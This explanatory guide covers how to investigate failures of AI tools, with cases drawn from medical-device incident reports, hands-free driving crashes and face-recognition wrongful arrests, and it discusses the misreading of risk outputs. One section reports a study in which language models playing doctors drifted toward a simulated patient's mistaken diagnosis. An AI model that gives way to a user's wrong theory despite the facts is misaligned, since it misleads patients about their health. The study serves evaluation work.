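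MAUDE contains only what people report. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on AI devices filed between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. They warn against concluding that those products are bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar concentration, with 489 reported events for 36 devices and none for the other 655. Some of those 655 probably failed without anyone reporting it. A review protocol, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, lists some reasons failures go unreported: staff do not connect the harm with the device, do not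 know how to report it, or work in places where people don't report problems.

A sudden rise in reports is also hard to interpret. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI. The FDA has since received at least 100, and at least 10 patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. TruDi's owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Without the number of operations before and after the change, nobody can calculate whether the risk rose. An increase that large is still a good reason to examine the case files.

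Many reports lack the detail to establish whether AI contributed at all. Every report that Babic and colleagues studied lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, 22% of reports lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Two reports were filed as deaths, but both deaths had been described as unrelated to the device. Other reports filed as malfunctions described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip in a glucose meter. In one report filed as an injury, the software had worked, but an analyst's error had made the result of a heart-scan analysis wrongly negative. An investigator who relied on the event codes alone would therefore undercount use errors. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming.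 The FDA cautions that such reports cannot establish blame by themselves.

Some failures never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful and stop looking at it. Nothing has malfunctioned, so nobody files a report, even when the doctors miss correct advice. They also imagine a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single result proves the tool wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Someone has to look at all 100 results together to find the fault.

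### Usage problems and recalls

Even if incident reports cannot measure how often devices fail, they might help predict which devices manufacturers will recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them. The researchers combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries and recorded which kinds of problem had ever come up for each device.

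Of the 31 devices with usage problems, meaning that people had not used the device as its maker expected, 12 were recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 devices (4%). After adjusting for other features of the devices, the researchers estimated a hazard ratio of 3.33, meaning that among devices not yet recalled, those with usage problems were being recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of otherwise similar devices. Under the researchers' model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.97 and 10.71 (the 95% credible interval).

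Usage problems are probably associated with recall, but the size of the association is almost unknown, because the interval includes both no association and a tenfold one. Ren and colleagues treated a feature as linked to recall if the probability of a ratio above 1 was at least 80%, a looser standard than the 95% or 97.5% that many readers will expect. Usage problems met this standard, and 2.5% of the probability lies below 0.97, so the probability of a ratio above 1 is between 80% and 97.5%.

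The design also prevents any conclusion about cause, so it does not support the paper's summary that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". The data record whether a usage problem was ever reported, but not whether the report came before the recall. A manufacturer that decides to correct a device may recall it in the United States and send a safety notice to European hospitals in the same month, in which case the "problem" and the "recall" are two records of one decision. Reports coded as having insufficient information were linked to recall about as strongly as usage problems were, with a hazard ratio of 3.09, although missing details in a report are unlikely to cause a recall. Lin and colleagues found that 39% of devices with any reported event had been recalled, against 4% of those without one. The link between usage problems and recalls may therefore partly reflect a general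 tendency for troubled devices to collect reports of every kind.

### Whose error it was

Ren and colleagues used a standard list of codes with separate entries for usage and for the human-device interface. They found usage problems for 31 devices and interface problems for only seven. The same event could often carry either code, and the choice may depend on who writes the report. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports in the Australian analysis.

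One of those reports describes a clinician who was planning radiotherapy from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen. The clinician accidentally clicked the wrong function, which moved the target area. A later review missed the change, and the first treatment was delivered to the wrong place. A manufacturer can truthfully write that the software carried out the user's command, but a human-factors specialist would ask why one stray click could move a radiation target without a warning, and why the reviewer's screen didn't make the change obvious. Several manufacturers in the set attributed events to the user without further analysis. A maker of radiotherapy software added in two reports that "usability improvements will be considered", which treats such slips as preventable through design.

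The disagreement can persist even when both sides accept the facts. Reuters found at least 16 reports claiming that heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one event and that some of the incidents came from problems with how data was displayed. If a display confused its users, "user confusion" is accurate, but the display's designers are the ones who need to fix the problem.

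*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took a light on the control panel to mean that a valve had closed, when it had stuck open. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, a design flaw that an account ending with "operator error" leaves uncorrected.

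The argument applies to people with limited control, and some users have more control than that. A lawyer has time to look up a citation, and a driver can choose not to drink. Users have duties, and an investigator who blamed every error on design would miss causes that only the user could have removed. To judge a particular case, the investigator has to establish what the person knew, what they could have done in the time available, and how the system helped or hindered them, but incident reports rarely contain any of this information.

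### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Both cars were in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, which steers and controls the speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules, investigated the crashes for two years. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs them from the cars' recording modules, police video, phone records and the damage to the vehicles.

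The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but a camera that tracks the driver's eyes had triggered two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, it recorded him looking mostly at the central screen, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time. He glanced ahead three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds according to the factual part of the report, or about one second according to its analysis. Throughout those five seconds, the monitoring system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

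The system rated him attentive because Ford built its timer to reset whenever the driver glances at the road, even briefly. The first warning comes only after the driver has looked away for five seconds without a break. A driver could therefore alternate between looking at the screen for four seconds and at the road for a fifth of a second, and look away 95% of the time without ever triggering a warning.

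The Philadelphia driver was traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She was probably also using her phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held up in front of it.

The NTSB divided the blame in its formal findings as follows.

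| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, because he relied too much on the automation | The driver was impaired by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone, because she over-relied on the automation and misused it |
| Contributing causes | The car could not detect and respond to the stopped vehicle; that vehicle stood in a traffic lane, possibly because its own driver was drunk | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit; Ford had not properly tied its speed control to the hands-free mode |
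| Criticised, but not listed as a cause | A brief glance reset the distraction timer | The monitoring system accepted a phone in the line of sight as the road |

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and use hands-free mode in work zones, and it criticised the Department of Transportation for issuing no guidelines on such systems. One board member accused the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a "lack of leadership", according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the hearing. NHTSA's defects office has opened an investigation, WardsAuto reports.

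Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk, and a spokesperson told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." This is consistent with the table. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. The equipment performed as built, and Ford's design relied on the driver to respond when the systems could not. Bainbridge doubted in 1983 that people can keep watching a machine that rarely requires their intervention. In the Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says that drivers with such systems switched on are much more likely than others to look at their phones or the car's screen.

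Elish's argument fits the San Antonio driver better than the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB found evidence that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, so he bears some responsibility, but the car classed him as attentive while he read a map. The Philadelphia driver made several dangerous choices that can't be blamed on the monitoring system. Even so, her car's braking system would have had a better chance if the car had not let her drive at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB recommended that Ford limit speeds in hands-free mode as well as fix the monitoring.

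### Guarding against hindsight

Investigators know that a crash happened before they start studying it, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who knows that a driver hit a stopped car may likewise feel that any sensible driver would have seen it.

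The NTSB worked out what information an attentive driver would have had. In San Antonio, the road gave a clear view for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the car's speed, and street lamps lit all the lanes. Investigators examined the stopped car's rear lights in a laboratory and found a stretched filament, which showed that a brake or parking light had been on when the car was hit. They also considered why a careful driver might have reacted late. Traffic was sparse, so drivers would not have expected a stopped car, and they have trouble seeing that a vehicle ahead is stationary until it begins to loom. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who briefly viewed road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

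A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without even cruise control, came upon the same stopped vehicle and changed lanes in time. One driver's success doesn't prove that most drivers would have managed it, but it is better evidence than an investigator's intuition.

The Philadelphia evidence was weaker. The stopped cars were in view for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, and would have been in view for 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. Another car swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash and may have blocked the view, but the module that tracked vehicles ahead kept only two seconds of data, so investigators could not tell when that car moved. They concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would "likely" have had time to begin avoiding the crash. The formal finding was firmer, stating that the Ford's driver had adequate opportunity.

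In both cases, the investigation does not show how often the same behavior ends without harm. Many drivers presumably glance between screen and road as the driver in the San Antonio crash did and get home safely, but crash investigations do not count them. Ford collects gaze data from a random selection of its cars, so it may be able to compare glances before crashes with those on uneventful trips. Investigators of advice tools can make a similar comparison with little effort. They can show reviewers the input and the screen without revealing the outcome, mix in cases that ended well, and ask what each reviewer would have decided. If most reviewers would also have accepted the wrong answer, blaming the person who accepted it explains very little.

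### Missing records and misleading names

Investigators can only reconstruct what somebody recorded. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved no data about the crash, perhaps because it lost power, and no federal rule requires a car to keep such data. The NTSB subpoenaed the records of the driver's second phone several times but never received them. Ford's data programmes did not transmit signals such as airbag deployment, so the company was slow to learn of either crash. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's national database of crashes with these systems is probably incomplete, a problem the database shares with MAUDE.

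Records can also show that the software was not at fault. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the car's self-driving feature was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, he had overridden the feature by pressing the accelerator all the way down. An analyst classifying the crash from the driver's statement alone would have attributed it to the software. Investigators still have to find out why he pressed the accelerator, because the pedal data show only that he did.

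Neither of the NTSB's statements of cause for the Ford crashes mentions marketing, but it has been a central complaint against Tesla. The company sold its system as "Full Self-Driving" although drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Experts and regulators called the name misleading, and Tesla has since added the word "Supervised". A name can shape what drivers expect before they use the system, but investigators cannot tell from a crash file how many drivers it misled.

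NHTSA, which can order recalls, looks for patterns across crashes. One investigation, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the company's system. Another covers crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control. Two months before the Katy crash, the agency moved that investigation up to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Any one of the drivers in those crashes may have been careless, but if the system repeatedly fails to warn people in fog, fixing the warning would protect both careful and careless drivers.

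## Checking what the tool was used for and what it was given

Some failures start before the model runs. A user may use the tool for a purpose its maker didn't intend, or give it bad input, such as a poor photograph, a wrong setting or a slanted account of the facts. An investigator can check for both problems without knowing how the model works.

### Comparing actual use with intended use

The investigator first lists the task, users and conditions that the maker specifies. For a medical device, these appear in the instructions and the regulator's approval documents. For other tools, the contract or the manual may be the only source. The investigator lists advertising claims separately, because they may go beyond the instructions and some users will have seen only the advertisements.

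The next step is to check a sample of real cases for any that fall outside the lists. Suppose the garden centre's app, which its maker offers for tomatoes, gets only 77 of 100 photographs right. The owner finds that 80 of the photographs show tomato leaves and 20 show other plants. The app got 72 of the tomato photographs right, which matches the 90% accuracy its maker claimed, but only 5 of the others, so misuse accounts for the whole shortfall.

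The user's purpose is harder to check, because a photograph doesn't show why someone took it. A customer who photographs a tomato leaf to find out whether the fruit is safe to eat gives the app an ordinary input, and may get a correct answer to a different question. To find such cases, the investigator has to ask users what they wanted to know.

### Heart attacks during a normal rhythm

Five of the 266 medical-device reports that Australian researchers coded involve this mistake. The device was an over-the-counter heart monitor that records the heart's electrical signal and classifies the rhythm as normal or as one of several irregular types. Five people had heart attacks while the monitor reported "normal sinus rhythm", the medical term for a normal, regular heartbeat.

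Nothing in the reports suggests that the readings were wrong. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks. In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and the heart can keep beating regularly while that muscle dies. These users misused the monitor by giving it a task outside its intended use, and they misinterpreted its readings by taking "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong.

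One of the five put off going to hospital because of the reading. That person had a completely blocked artery and "probably suffered more damage" because of the delay. Of the other four, two did not delay, including one who checked the monitor and called an ambulance anyway two minutes later. One may have delayed, and the last report is unclear.

The manufacturer attributed the events to use error and pointed to the label's warning that the monitor is not for detecting heart attacks. But a label works only if users read it, understand it and remember it at the right moment. If 60% of buyers read the warning, 60% of those understand how an irregular rhythm differs from a heart attack, and half of those remember this while frightened and in pain, the label protects 18% of buyers, while every buyer sees the word "normal" on the screen. A sixth report came from someone with a pacemaker who learned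 only after buying the monitor that it was unsuitable for them and wanted a more prominent warning.

A notice beside the result could tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, whatever the reading. This would at least reach people when they need it, but the maker would have to test whether they act on it.

### Stroke software that cannot rule out a stroke

Professionals also misjudge what a tool is for. Some software checks scans for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke, and flags suspicious ones so that a specialist reads them sooner. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022), a letter to healthcare providers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that information from real-world use suggested providers "may not be aware" of this purpose. The software cannot rule out a blockage, and some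 products do not cover every artery in the brain.

A miss rate that is tolerable when software only sorts the queue of scans can be dangerous when doctors use it for diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients have a blockage and the software flags 90 of them. If a specialist reads every scan, the other 10 patients wait longer, but if the team treats an unflagged scan as clear, those 10 may go home untreated.

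The letter gives no number of cases. The Australian researchers included known products of this kind in their search of reports up to October 2021 and found no events involving them. That is weak evidence of proper use, since misuse without a malfunction often goes unreported.

Use outside the label can be appropriate. BioWorld notes that US clinicians may use medical products in ways the label does not cover. Such use is easier to justify when a doctor knows the product's limits and has evidence for the new use than when the doctor has never heard of the limits.

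### Face-recognition leads treated as identifications

Face-recognition software converts a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image, into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of stored photographs. It returns a list of the most similar faces, each with a similarity score. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else. A large database also contains many lookalikes. Florida's statewide system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one image in a million resembled a suspect closely enough to mislead people, the system would have held about 38 such images.

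The sheriff's office that runs the Florida system describes it as "an investigative tool only", according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, filed the lawsuit with other lawyers for Robert Dillon, so the complaint gives one side's account. Someone had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The system was searched using grainy surveillance images and returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a photo line-up. Police arrested him in August 2024. He lived more than 300 miles away and told them he had never been to the town. The ACLU alleges that police did not tell the judge that the suspect was reportedly a regular customer, or that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

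The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match, though it appeared to. When software selects an innocent person, it does so because that person resembles the culprit. Police then add photographs of other people who resemble the person selected, and who will usually look less like the culprit. A witness who picks the closest face is therefore likely to repeat the software's mistake. In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs.

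In other cases, an officer simply compared the two photographs. Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, describe differences that should have raised doubts. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests. These are cases of over-reliance on the tool, because ordinary police work would have given a better answer.

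The count of 15 comes from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026). It does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Adding him brings the total to at least 16. Adding Jason Vernau of Miami, who appears in an earlier Washington Post investigation but not on the ACLU's list, brings it to at least 17. Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports on a Jacksonville man who may already be among the 15.

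Nobody knows how many searches police ran over the same period, so these counts can't give an error rate. They also lag well behind events. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case didn't become public until April 2026.

It is debatable whether the software was at fault in these cases. It is designed to list similar faces, which can include innocent lookalikes, and the list does no harm as long as detectives treat it as people to check. But the ACLU cites tests that found higher rates of false matches for women, people of colour, and the young and old. A more accurate model would list fewer innocent people, and detectives would arrest fewer of those listed if they checked the list properly.

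Courts have begun to consider the misuse itself. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit in November 2026. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". In Cleveland, a trial judge threw out evidence in a murder case because police had not disclosed that their search warrant relied on face recognition, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

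### Four causes of misuse

The right correction depends on why people use the tool outside its limits. The four causes below leave different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Correction to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the limits | Users cannot state the limit when asked, and stop once someone explains it | Training, and a reminder beside the result |
| Misleading name or marketing | New users make the mistake from the first day and repeat the maker's wording; people who see a neutral name make it less often | A new name and accurate advertisements |
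| Gradual extension to new tasks | Dated records show early uses within the limits and later ones further outside, although nobody approved the change | Tests on the new task, and regular reviews of what people use the tool for |
| Deliberate shortcut | Users can state the limit, exceed it more often when busy, and leave the tool out of their records | More time, supervision, or a check they cannot skip |

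A case from Reno, Nevada, points to ignorance. After a casino's face-recognition system matched Jason Killinger to someone else, a police officer named Jager arrested him. According to Biometric Update, Jager testified that the department's custom and policy was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. He has since attended training and admits that he would not make the same decision again. The custom may also have developed gradually, but showing that would require dated records.

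Officers who break a written policy may not be taking a deliberate shortcut. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, quotes the Washington Post's finding that most such arrests broke the departments' own rules on corroboration. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match". An officer who writes that may be cutting corners or may sincerely believe it. The policy itself may also give officers little help. The ACLU complains that Jacksonville Beach's policy told officers to treat matches as leads without specifying what further evidence they needed.

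Leaving the software out of a warrant application is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because it suggests that the officer expected the judge to object. In Kentucky, the judge found "good reason" to believe that Osorio's warrant would have failed if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. But an officer who considers a match conclusive could leave out the details because they seem unimportant, so an investigator should ask the officer to explain the policy in their own words.

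Some users don't know that a tool was involved. A bank's investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a mailing list, and someone on the list ran a face-recognition search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face-recognition software, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail. Training those two departments in face recognition might not have helped, because they didn't know it had been used. A rule that every match must carry a note of its source could have made a difference.

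A misleading name can describe a whole product, as with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", or just one part of a tool. Some face-recognition systems call the similarity score a "confidence score", so officers may read 93% as a 93% chance that they have the right person. The score measures only how similar two numerical codes are. An investigator could test the effect of the name by showing two groups of officers the same result, labelled "similarity score" for one group and "confidence score" for the other, and asking each group what they would do next.

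Causes can also combine. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, Dr. Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance on the stroke software may come from teams trying to do what is best for a patient under tight time constraints. The FDA's letter reminds doctors of the software's limits, which helps those who did not know them but does not ease the time pressure on those who did.

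### Wrong settings and badly placed patients

Even when people use a tool for the right task, they can give it the wrong information. In one of the device reports, someone performing a heart ultrasound used their own imaging settings instead of the manufacturer's. The scan did not show signs of a severe leak in a heart valve, treatment was delayed, and the patient died. Nobody could determine how much the delay contributed to the death.

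Radiotherapy software calculates a dose for the body and equipment that staff describe to it, so a wrong description can lead to radiation in the wrong place or the wrong amount. In one case, staff set the position of a patient's jaw incorrectly, which put the treatment a centimetre off the plan. In another, a manual override made the software treat the patient's body as water, and the patient received 10% too much radiation. In a third case, the dose was wrong because the couch in the treatment room had a different density from the one in the software's model.

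Poor input can come from the equipment or the surroundings as well as from the user. In 15 of the 266 reports, the equipment captured flawed data, such as an image with its edge missing. In Thai clinics, poor lighting spoiled the eye photographs that nurses took for a screening tool. An investigator who finds a bad input therefore still has to find out what caused it.

The arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, shows that an input error can go unnoticed when one organisation relies on another's search. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the neighbouring West Fargo department had run a facial recognition search on the photograph from a fake identity card. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also used surveillance pictures of the person who carried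 the card. A search on the card's photograph can at best identify the person in it, who may not be the person who walked into the bank. Lipps spent more than five months in custody. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she sued Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September.

### Correcting the input to see whether the output changes

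Rerunning a case with only the input corrected shows whether the bad input caused the failure. Fargo's police chief took a first step towards such a test when he sent the surveillance pictures to the state's face-recognition database. If that search does not return Lipps, the choice of photograph probably explains how she became a suspect, although the change of database could also explain the different result. If it does return her, the software has produced the same lead from a suitable picture, and the failure was in how detectives used that lead.

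Sometimes nobody can correct the original input. Investigators cannot rescan the ultrasound patient who died, but they could scan a volunteer with a known valve leak under both sets of settings. They should also ask whether an ordinary user could have supplied the better input. If the radiotherapy software gives the right dose only when staff enter the couch's density, and no hospital document records that density, staff can hardly be expected to enter it correctly.

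### Patients who push their own diagnosis

People who consult chatbots about their health often leave out symptoms, but they can also mislead a model while telling it everything. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested this with 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam. A language model played both a neutral patient, who described the case plainly, and a biased patient, who believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the facts that seemed to support it and played down the rest. The researchers instructed both to keep the relevant clinical facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model playing the doctor chose one of four answers.

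| Model | Correct with neutral patient | Correct with biased patient | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

With the biased patient, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo did no better on this exam than guessing, which would score 25%. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's mistaken belief, and treat this as a sign that the models conformed. This is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because with three wrong answers, a third of random errors would match by chance, and the researchers had given the patient the most tempting wrong answer.

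Instructions to watch for bias brought small and inconsistent improvements, as did making the models' replies less random. Giving the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, for the final answer worked much better, raising accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most models. Some of the gain may come from o1-mini being better at exams. But it worked from the same biased conversations, so those conversations must have contained enough information for a right answer in many of the cases the first model got wrong.

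This makes it hard to blame the patient's input. Patients often have a theory about what is wrong, and a chatbot for the public has to handle that. If the input contains the facts and the model's answer still follows the patient's theory, that is a model fault under the definition used here, even though a more neutral question would have avoided it.

The percentages do not describe current chatbots, since all six models date from 2024 or earlier. The simulated patients were also designed to be unusually stubborn, and real ones may give way when a chatbot disagrees. The method still works on a newer model. An investigator can rewrite a real user's message to remove the user's theory while keeping all the facts, then run both versions many times to see whether the theory changes the advice.

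### When a maker should have foreseen the misuse

A maker who warns against a misuse has evidently foreseen it. The heart monitor's label ruled out using it to detect heart attacks. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the face-recognition company Clearview AI puts a disclaimer on its search results saying they are not a reliable identification. A warning therefore does not settle whether the user alone was at fault. The investigator also has to ask whether the maker could have done more at a reasonable cost. Rules for medical devices already require makers to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee.

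A maker can predict some misuse from why people buy a tool. People buy heart monitors because they worry about their hearts, so they are likely to use one when they have chest pain. A maker of face-recognition software has much less reason to expect that detectives will run a search on the photograph from a forged card and arrest the person in it.

A software company may foresee a misuse without being able to prevent it. It can put a clearer notice on its results, but it cannot stop an officer from applying for a warrant. Police departments and lawmakers have that power, and Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face-recognition match and a photo line-up. This gives officers a more definite instruction than "leads only".

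A maker should also foresee more as it gains experience with its product. When the heart monitor first went on sale, its manufacturer may not have expected people to rely on it during a heart attack, but the first of the five reports gave the company reason to expect this.

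## Checking how people read the output

The "normal rhythm" reading that people trusted during a heart attack was correct, but it didn't rule out a heart attack. Users can misread output in a similar way even when they give a tool the right task and a good input. Usage records rarely reveal this because they show what people did after seeing the screen, which may not reflect what they thought it meant. An investigator has to work out what the output can mean and then ask users what they think it means.

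### What a flag means

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It flags 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy people unflagged (its specificity). A person with a flag has an 8.3% chance of being ill, but a reader could easily take the chance to be 90%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
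| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 90 of the 100 ill people, but it also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 people with a flag are ill. With percentages, the same calculation takes a formula known as Bayes' rule:

chance of illness given a flag = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

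Here *p* is the share of people who are ill, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the share of healthy people the tool flags. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes the two usual mistakes. The inverse fallacy is confusing the chance that an ill person is flagged (90%) with the chance that a flagged person is ill (8.3%). Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how rare the disease is.

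The 8.3% holds only for this group. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of every 10,000 patients have the disease, the same tool flags 900 ill people and 900 healthy ones, so a flag is right half the time. A doctor who moves from the clinic to a screening programme may keep interpreting a flag the same way. The investigator therefore needs to know how common the disease is among the people these users see, which the maker's accuracy figures do not show.

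### Counts instead of percentages

The three percentages in the formula are hard to combine because one refers to everyone, one to the ill and one to the healthy. Counts that all start from the same 10,000 people, which psychologists call natural frequencies, are easier to use. Of the people flagged, 90 are ill and 990 are not.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave experienced physicians the same information as either percentages or counts. They told 24 physicians that 0.3% of people had bowel cancer, that a screening test caught half of the cases, and that it gave a false alarm for 3% of healthy people. They then asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the cancer. The right answer is about 5%, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received the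 information as counts, and 16 of them found the right answer.

A systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, also found five studies, three of them randomised, in which people made better estimates from natural frequencies than from probabilities. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists. Given percentages, 21% of them could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After the researchers taught them to translate percentages into counts, 87% could. The study tested training, so it doesn't show that a new display alone would have helped as much.

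Counts do not help everyone, since a third of the second group of physicians still got the answer wrong. The experiments also gave people every number they needed, but a deployed tool may show only a flag. Even a doctor who is good at Bayes' rule can't apply it without knowing how common the disease is and how often the tool raises false alarms. The maker or the hospital would have to calculate the result and show it on the screen, for example "about 8 in 100 people with this flag have the disease".

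### Scores that rank people

Someone flagged in the screening example is about eight times as likely to be ill as the average person in the group. That is a relative risk, and a reader who sees "eight times the risk" may easily forget that the absolute risk is only 8.3%.

Many risk scores are relative in this way. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* explains that some tools sort people into tenths, so that a score of 1 puts a defendant in the least risky tenth of those assessed. Suppose such a tool ranks 1,000 defendants, 50 of whom will miss their court date. If 15 of those 50 are among the 100 people with a score of 10, defendants with the top score are three times as likely as average to miss court, but 85 of the 100 will turn up. A judge who takes a score of 10 to mean that a defendant is almost certain to miss court is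 wrong, even though the tool has ranked people well.

People can make the same mistake with scales that have fewer levels. *Requirement 4*, a chapter of that report, points out that people naturally assume the levels of a five-point scale cover equal ranges of risk, with the top level meaning 80% to 100%. On one American pretrial scale, only 35% of defendants at the top level missed court or were arrested again before trial.

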